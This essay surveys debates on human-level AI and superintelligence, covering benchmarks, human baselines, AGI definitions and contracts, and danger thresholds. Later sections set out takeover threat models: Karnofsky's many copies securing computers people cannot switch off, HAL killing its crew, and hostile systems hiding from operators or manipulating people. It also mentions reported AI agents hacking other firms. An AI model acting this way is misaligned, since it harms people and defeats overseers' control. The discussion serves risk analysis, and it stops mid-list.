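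This argument is strong against infinite growth but weak against a large, limited gain. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, speeding up the rest can still make the whole go almost ten times as fast. Thorstad himself says that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

A fast mind might still have to wait for data. It could need millions of recorded examples of every job before it could do them all well, and collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and similar objections and concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Sceptics reply that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that an AI can only practise running a hospital ward,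 for example, by working in one. Coding and mathematics suit a fast mind unusually well because a computer can check each attempt immediately.

#### Does more computing power bring proportionate gains?

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

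How slow this progress looks depends on the unit. The survey measures chess strength in Elo ratings, and a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in a player's odds of winning. Weather forecasts support Thorstad's argument better, because people want accuracy and days of warning, and both have improved only gradually.

The objection is also weaker against speed alone. An assistant that does a month's reading in an afternoon saves the analyst a month, even if it is no more intelligent than she is. Thorstad's argument counts against the further claim that this speed makes each new generation proportionately better at designing the next.

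### When AI writes the code and people review it

Software teams have already sped up writing code much more than the rest of their work. A programmer usually submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the code becomes part of the product. AI tools can write these changes in minutes, but human reviewers read no faster than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. The researchers used its internal records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, to compare each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI. To account for other trends, they compared these changes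 with those of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

Output per engineer took until the tenth month to nearly double. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with experience. By the end, the company labelled around 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. Code projects begun since 2022 benefited most, while older ones barely gained.

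The extra code roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer handled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more of the code than people were. People increasingly approved changes without comment.

Under Amdahl's law, slow reviews should have limited the company's gain. They limited it less than they might have because software took over much of the reviewing and people seem to have looked less closely. Measured quality did not suffer, as developers reversed or repaired changes about as often as before. But those measures would not show slower damage, such as a team gradually ceasing to understand its own product.

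The study has an unusually good record of who used AI and when, and the company took no part in the analysis. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The number of pull requests is also only a rough measure of useful work, especially after managers have made it a target. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal site and treat its results as an upper bound on what other firms can expect. In earlier studies they review, people using AI completed tasks 21% to 56% faster in controlled experiments, while experienced open-source developers were 19% slower.

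Open-source projects show a similar but less clear change in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code for AI research and development. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Because this group's rate was already low before coding agents, AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

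Careful review of AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, where human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments and corrections on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A team that kept its old standard of review would then have more changes to read and spend more time on each one.

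## Is there a human level for a machine to reach?

Human reviewers would no longer slow a software team down if a program could check code as well as they do. "As well as people" sounds like a definite point on the way to superintelligence, but some critics consider it a red herring. They make three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- Intelligence has no single scale on which anyone could rank both people and machines.
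- People differ too much for any one level to count as human.
- A machine that equalled people at everything would already be far ahead of them at most things.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Bostrom described progress toward superintelligence as a climb up a single scale, with human level partway up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human level a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people tend to stop treating an achievement as a sign of intelligence once a machine manages it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how much each ability should count.

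Suppose a machine scores 95 for memory and 40 for planning, while a typical person scores 70 for both. If the two abilities count equally, the machine averages 67.5 and is below human level. If memory counts for 60% and planning for 40%, it averages 73 and is above it. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong.

Human level is arguably an unprincipled standard because it treats one species' strengths as the measure of intelligence in general. People learn languages easily, but they are poor at abstract logic, read slowly and forget much of what they learn. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

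The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far ahead of people in some ways and far behind in others. Many researchers call this pattern a jagged profile. Schneider points out that even if developers fixed a chatbot's weaknesses, its strengths would have to be "dumbed down" before it resembled a normal person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to advance without ever having a humanlike range of abilities.

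Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, yet nobody can say where that puts squirrels on a scale of intelligence.

Kelly's conclusion is too strong. If the machine in the example scored 95 and 80, it would beat the typical person under any weighting of the two abilities. Weights matter only when each side leads at something. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a large lead in virtually all domains, therefore makes sense without a single scale. Human level is harder to locate because it falls in the range where a machine leads at some tasks and trails at others.

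The argument that AI will rapidly improve itself doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with one value. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Bostrom allows for a profile of many abilities. Bostrom also wrote that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. MIRI argues that rapid self-improvement requires machines to get better at programming machines, and their other important abilities to improve along with that. Researchers can measure whether abilities do improve together.

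### Is human intelligence general?

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general at all. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. If a device scrambled the order of the fibres in the same way every time, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that even an infant with this device would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex has mostly local connections, so it depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

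The travelling salesman problem is another example. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when researchers ask for the longest route, people do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining city.

Yampolskiy defines AGI as a system that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By that definition, people aren't general intelligences, and a machine that only matched them wouldn't be AGI. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

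Deutsch would probably reply that a person could work out how the device scrambled the fibres and build another device to unscramble them. Even if LeCun and Yampolskiy are right, their examples only count against calling people "general". A machine can still match a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, however specialised those people are.

### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. A model that is good at mathematics, for example, is more likely than others to be good at programming. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904, and he proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain it.

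Researchers measure the strength of this pattern by how much of the variation in scores a single number per test-taker can account for. In people, that share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). It is higher for language models. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten. An earlier analysis of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, found about 66%.

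The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2, it scores 88%. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which in the original paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then have comparable numbers even if they never took the same test, because other models took both tests.

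Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors are consistent, with several of Anthropic's Claude models doing better than it predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The index has no human level. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and as the website Globaia explains, only the distances between models' scores are meaningful. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 therefore doesn't mean it is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

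#### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Scores on different tests can rise together without a general ability. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and reading skill rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, language models tend to improve at everything as developers make them larger. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size. Scores may also rise together because models learn from much of the same text and their developers try to do well on the same tests.

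The pattern may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released starting in September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The later group contained four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

All of these analyses compare models with each other, and people may not fit on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were models. At first, average people came out above experts. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions and visual puzzles, which people find easy and models have found hard. They had tested experts on difficult science. Under the formula, average people therefore got credit for solving very hard problems. The groups came out in the expected order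 only after the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks.

Measured on four scales instead of one, the best models of August 2026 were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, about level with skilled non-specialists at long tasks that require tools, and below human experts at abstract puzzles. These positions are uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores were available, and some runs of the calculation put the models below even average people at the puzzles. Even so, the critics seem to be right that no single scale can measure both people and machines, though one works fairly well for ranking models.

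### Which people?

If we keep to technical and scientific tests, a single scale becomes more reasonable. People are then spread widely along it.

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled people outside their own field | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Above every model in the data |
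| Top performers | 4.53 | Above every model in the data |

These are the Policy Lab's estimates from early 2026, when the strongest model in its data was GPT-5, at 2.81. Top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. The Lab extended the trend in a straight line and forecast that models would match top performers around October 2027. A machine could therefore be at human level in 2022 or not until 2027, depending on which people it has to match.

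Chess skill varies just as widely. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. By the Elo formula, an average player would score about one point in every 2,850 games against someone with that top rating.

All people together are a much higher standard than any one of them, because a group can correct its members' mistakes. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. Members of a group can also specialize in different subjects. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that an AI combining the abilities of all existing programs would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

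### How long does it take to cross the human range?

Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. If he is right, a machine that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this idea with machines' progress on particular tasks, and the organisation has since timed that progress in more detail for several of them.

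| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Top human level, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

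Choosing the end points takes some judgement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated higher than any person. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, because winning a match doesn't prove that the machine was stronger overall. The starting rating of 800 is uncertain, since it comes from an unsourced chart. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which didn't play in tournaments. AI Impacts (2020) covers StarCraft.

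In board games, the human range was wide enough that computers took decades to cross it. They kept improving after they passed the best human players, and by July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above the human record.

This is weak evidence about general-purpose AI, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Most of the tasks are board games, and progress could be much faster if AI began to improve itself. The two crossings that began most recently were the quickest. Computers took three years to go from untrained to trained human level at labelling photographs, and the Policy Lab estimates that general-purpose models took about as long to go from the level of average people to that of experts on technical tests.

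### Would parity everywhere already be superiority?

Critics of the idea of human level also argue that a machine whose abilities are uneven would be well ahead of people at other things by the time it matched them at its weakest skills.

Suppose there are 100 tasks. On each task, the machine's lead is its score minus the median person's, so the lead is negative where the machine is worse. Measure all the leads in a common unit, and suppose they vary across the tasks in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The lowest of 100 random values from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so

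lead on the weakest task ≈ average lead − 2.5σ

When the machine reaches human level on its weakest task, it leads humans by 2.5σ on average and by about 5σ on its best task.

If σ is as large as the standard deviation of ability among people, then when the machine first matches the median person on its weakest task, it already does better than 99.4% of people on a typical task. It leads the median person by more than one standard deviation on about 93 of the 100 tasks. That may or may not count as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, because Bostrom's definition doesn't say how much is enough.

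Dividing the work into more tasks would increase the average lead, from 1.5σ with ten tasks to 3.2σ with a thousand. If the machine's leads on different tasks are strongly correlated, the 100 tasks behave more like a smaller number. Developers may also concentrate on the tasks the machine does worst, which would reduce the spread. But a few hard-to-fix weaknesses could make the average lead much larger by the time the last one is gone.

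A machine whose average lead over people is zero is still worse than them at about half of the tasks, so using the average as the test doesn't solve the problem. Only a machine with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people would equal them at everything at once.

#### Why the weakest task still matters

Those who defend human level as a meaningful threshold can reply that a single weak task may limit performance on a whole job. Suppose the analyst's report takes ten steps, and a failure at any one ruins it. The assistant succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps but only 20% of the time at the tenth, which is persuading a company's managers to answer awkward questions. It then produces a good report 18% of the time. Becoming perfect at the other nine steps would raise that rate only to 20%, while reaching 99% at the tenth would raise it to 90%.

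Until then, the firm needs the analyst for the tenth step, and the rest of the work has to wait for her. Once the assistant can do that step as well as she can, all the work runs forty times as fast, except for the wait for the managers' answers. Matching the analyst at its weakest task can therefore cause a sudden change, even though the assistant has long been far ahead at most of the others.

This is a good reason to watch for parity, but only one job at a time. Each job has its own hardest step for a machine, so machines will reach the threshold at different times in different jobs. The relevant level is the one the job requires, which may be lower or higher than what people usually achieve.

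### How do researchers measure people?

A claim that a machine has surpassed humans is only as reliable as the measurement of human performance. The human baselines that the Policy Lab collected vary widely in who took the test and how.

| Benchmark | People tested | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Specialists with or working toward a PhD in the field | 81.2% |
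| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with or working toward a PhD in another field | 21.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| MATH | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 40 students and experts in teams, with four and a half hours and internet access | 35% collectively |
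| VPCT (visual puzzles) | Three volunteers | 100% |

A model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond would be above one group of experts and below the other. The people from other fields scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on these four-option questions. On MATH, the Lab used two individuals to represent whole groups. The two individuals' scores cover problems of all levels, but the Lab compared them with models' scores on the hardest level alone.

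The baseline for labelling photographs is no better. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) uses results from five people, made up of staff at AI Impacts, which produced the study, and a few of their friends. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The program that passed "untrained human level" in 2012 got 84.7% right, which beat the median but not the best of the five.

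A human baseline depends on the test conditions as much as on who takes the test. Some testers pay for correct answers or allow internet searches, while others set short time limits. Leaving out people who fail also changes the baseline. METR's human times include only people who completed the task, and the ARC-AGI-3 baseline includes only people who finished the level. According to the Policy Lab, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons with AI.

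Machines' scores have faults of their own. Kearns describes models whose training data included test questions, and benchmarks whose official answers are wrong. Small changes, such as using different names in an arithmetic problem, can shift a model's score considerably. Faults in the comparison can favour either side. Leaked questions raise a model's score, wrong official answers can lower it, and careless human test-takers make people look less capable than they are.

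#### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. After that, it can't show how far ahead of people a model is, or which of two strong models is better. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that language models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems published in 2021.

The much harder benchmarks that replaced it are also becoming less useful. Experts need hours or days to solve a single problem in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 40.7% on its first three tiers and 31.3% on the fourth, and later models have scored far higher on both. Harder tests also make human performance more difficult to measure, because few experts can attempt them and each attempt takes a long time.

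High benchmark scores don't guarantee dependable work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that AI is improving faster than the tests that measure it, yet agents still fail about one in three attempts. Comparing a machine with people is most informative when both have the same questions, time and tools, and even then the result applies only to that kind of question.

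### Two ways to score AGI

Some researchers have tried to make the standard explicit. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder instead of a single threshold:

1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
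4. Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI" rates a system's generality separately from its performance. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it can be better at some. ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 were competent at a few things, such as writing short essays, but overall they counted only as emerging AGI. Today's systems are much stronger. The levels define which people a machine has to match, but not which tasks make up "most".

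*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, specifies the tasks. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each a maximum of ten points. A system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Four of the ten abilities concern speed or memory, where machines are supposed to have an advantage. GPT-5 did badly on them:

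| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Working memory | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |

It therefore earned 11 of the 40 points for speed and memory, compared with 46 of the 60 for everything else, including full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. The zero reflects its fixed weights, which meant it kept nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a long context window can hide this weakness without fixing it.

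The equal weights are open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that another choice would be just as reasonable. A system could score 90% and still be unable to learn anything lasting, which would rule it out for many jobs. The ten separate scores are more useful than the total because they show what a system lacks.

### Is current AI already AGI?

Researchers still disagreed about this in 2026, partly because they were using different standards. Krakauer writes that "in strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence", because one factor accounts for most of the variation in their scores. But a group of weak models could show the same pattern while scoring lower than people on every test. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Krakauer builds on, prefer the term "artificial general achievement". They think the tests mostly measure acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence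 of fluid intelligence.

The Policy Lab claimed that models had passed domain experts. A LessWrong commenter objected that this clearly couldn't be true in some sense, because average people and experts were still employable. The Lab replied that it meant only that models had matched or beaten experts' accuracy on closed-ended technical questions, not that they could replace experts at work.

Employment is a poor test of ability, since firms may be slow to adopt a new tool or may need a person for one step that the machine can't do. But the commenter was right that most jobs involve more than answering well-defined questions. ARC Prize was similarly cautious when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, even though the model scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with one of its two harnesses.

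The case that AGI has arrived is strongest if the standard is a typical adult and the tasks are written questions about science, mathematics or programming. It is weaker under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. By OpenAI's own estimate, its agents in October 2026 completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although research is harder than much other work. A system that can't form lasting memories isn't AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, however well it does on the other nine abilities the definition covers.

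Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the labels and ask how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, and in how many different environments. In their view, a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on one kind of test doesn't prove that the system has general intelligence either.

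## Which threshold matters for danger?

Whether a model counts as AGI is mostly an argument about words unless a contract, ban or safety rule depends on the answer. Several of these now use AGI or superintelligence as a threshold, but developers' own safety policies mostly rely on narrower tests, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems.

### A contract that ended at AGI

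OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft under a partnership that began in 2019, but Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows this condition through the companies' announcements. He points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than "most economically valuable work", the test in OpenAI's charter. The charter doesn't specify, for example, whether a system that did better than people at 60% of tasks would meet the test if those tasks accounted for only 40% of all wages.

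A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit. According to a report by The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Judging whether systems could do that requires a forecast, unlike counting profits already made. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a highly capable model that nobody had found a way to sell would fail the test even if a much weaker one with a billion paying customers might pass.

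TechRadar describes the original clause as rather vague and says only OpenAI could invoke it. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, it would face limits on computation, which engineers can measure.

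The panel settled who would decide, but its members would still have needed a definition of AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 only repeated that the contractual definition had not changed. In April, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, which leaves the companies much less to argue about. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

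### Superintelligence in politics and law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the statement describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and keep control. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

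Developers learn most of what a model can do by testing it after training, so they might not discover that they had broken such a ban until the system existed. Regulators would need an earlier warning sign. The threshold is also so high that a machine could surpass every human hacker and still be legal if it trailed people at a few dozen ordinary mental tasks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower bar for superintelligence. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many researchers would use "AGI" for a system that only matches people in most domains. The last condition would also be hard to test, because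 it concerns what a system might do to itself later.

The US government now uses a far looser meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). For now, the new term has the same definition in federal law as the old one. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people define. This definition is easy to apply, but it is broad enough to include a program that recommends films.

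The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name on the grounds that today's leading systems do much more than imitate separate parts of human intelligence. The definition doesn't require a system to do any of this. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which Arnold & Porter note only Congress could enact. If Congress did, existing AI laws could cover different products. In late November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

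On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of six technology companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced of their time, should monitor them, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Despite the accord's title, these commitments apply whether or not anyone has decided that a model is superintelligent.

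California's 2025 law on frontier AI takes a different approach, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to ability. For example, a different harness sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training.

### Tests for particular abilities

In their safety policies, developers assess what a model could help someone do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a Critical level for cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

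Anthropic defines two levels of AI capability relating to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it can significantly help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

For these two levels, Anthropic compares what people can do with and without the model, whereas a human-level test compares the model with a person. CB-1 can lie below expert parity, because a model that is worse than a specialist at every part of a project might still make a beginner much more capable. CB-2 may lie above expert parity, because a team of specialists might gain little from a model that only matches a specialist.

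Anthropic also asks whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research, so that two years of progress at the earlier rate now takes one. This test measures the combined effect of all copies of the AI. By Amdahl's law, the pace would double if AI did 60% of the work six times as fast, even if people still did the other 40% and no copy reasoned better than a good engineer. If AI could speed up only 40% of the work, research would become at most 1.67 times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly.

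| Test | What it could detect that a human-level test would miss | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | An expert hacker that is poor at most other work | A skilled manipulator with only moderate technical ability |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Dangerous help from a model that is no better than a specialist | A system that does harm in some other field |
| Anthropic's doubled research pace | The joint effect of many fast copies of ordinary ability | A dangerous system that nobody uses for AI research |

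These tests are all less exact than they look. Two evaluators could disagree about what counts as "significant" help. The company would need months of records to detect a doubled research pace, and would then have to separate AI's contribution from that of new chips and staff. A model may also fail a test because its harness is poor or the testers gave up too early. The developer usually judges its own model's results, so an outside auditor of the kind the accord describes could help considerably.

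A list of dangerous abilities can also leave out an important one. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in 2025, although Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* includes it among the skills that would make a highly capable AI dangerous. A broad comparison with people could show that a machine had become unusually good at something nobody had thought to list.

Human level also matters because most large crimes need many participants, any of whom can refuse to take part or tell the police. If machines could do all the work, even no better than the people they replaced, the organiser would no longer need those people's consent. A test of whether machines can do whole jobs might detect this change, but a test of hacking or weapons knowledge would not.

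### Does a catastrophe need a better mind?

Bengio calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He calls it "superdangerous" if it could also threaten humanity when its goals would have catastrophic results. Whether a superhuman AI is superdangerous depends mostly on what it is good at. An AI that surpassed people at translation, weather forecasting and proving theorems would be superhuman by his definition, but might be far less dangerous than one that excelled at strategy, manipulation and hacking.

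Bengio doesn't think an AI has to beat people at everything before it can do catastrophic harm. A system that can't do physical work might pay or manipulate people into doing it, and they might not know they were working for a machine. He adds that even a virus, which has almost no intelligence, could destroy humanity. A virus is dangerous largely because it copies itself faster than people can respond, so it is a better example of the danger of speed and numbers than of good reasoning.

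Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that a large number of human-level systems could be enough to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and he estimated that whoever trained it could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, the computation used in training could run about 320 million copies for a year.

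If these copies shared a hostile goal, they could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and try to secure computers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky's essay is about whether they could defeat people if they tried, and it doesn't attempt to show that they would try.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation, there would be 320,000 of them, about the number of employees at a large company. Identical copies would also have the same weaknesses. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and a hundred million copies making those same attempts would have failed too. To succeed, they would have needed to divide the work differently or learn something that none of them knew at the start.

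Karnofsky's argument shows that a group of copies could be dangerous even if no member thought better than a person, and testing one copy at a time would miss that danger. The argument doesn't show that danger begins well below superintelligence in every sense of the word, because Bostrom might call hundreds of millions of well-organised copies a collective superintelligence.

#### Ordinary faults at great speed

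The argument that future machines would be "super-equipped" but no more intelligent than people has difficulties as a theory of intelligence, but it also includes a claim about risk, that the main danger is an ordinary fault multiplied by speed and scale. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 must make sure a mission succeeds while hiding the mission's purpose from the crew, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. HAL didn't need to be a genius to do this, because it already controlled the ship's life support.

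The size of such an accident is roughly

harm = harmful actions per hour × number of copies × hours until someone stops them

Suppose the analyst misreads a column of currencies and makes five errors a day for two days, ten in total, before a colleague notices. The assistant works forty times as fast, so it would make 400 errors in the same two days, and a thousand copies would make 400,000. To keep the total at ten, someone would have to stop all the copies within about a second and a half of working time.

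Neither a human-level test nor a test of hacking ability measures what a system has permission to control or how quickly anyone could stop it. Operators can restrict that control and make the system faster to stop by requiring approval for irreversible actions, limiting how many copies start at once and using software that automatically halts unusual activity. Those who make this argument find it hopeful because operators can take these steps and engineers already understand many of the faults.

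This account fits accidents better than deliberate harm. A system that misreads currencies doesn't try to hide its mistakes, but one pursuing a goal its operators opposed would have a reason to avoid detection. Better reasoning could help it stay undetected longer, so the quality of its thinking would still affect the total harm.

AI systems with jagged profiles have already caused security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* cites 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

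### Would people have comparable AI on their side?

Critics of these arguments reply that by the time anyone could build a hostile system, companies and governments would have similar systems that could help defend people by repairing software, watching for intrusions and helping to design vaccines. How the hostile system compared with these defending systems would then matter much more than whether it was above human level.

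Bengio's FAQ offers a way to see how much depends on this reply. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford
- *B*: that, if so, somebody deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal
- *C*: that, if so, somebody's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself
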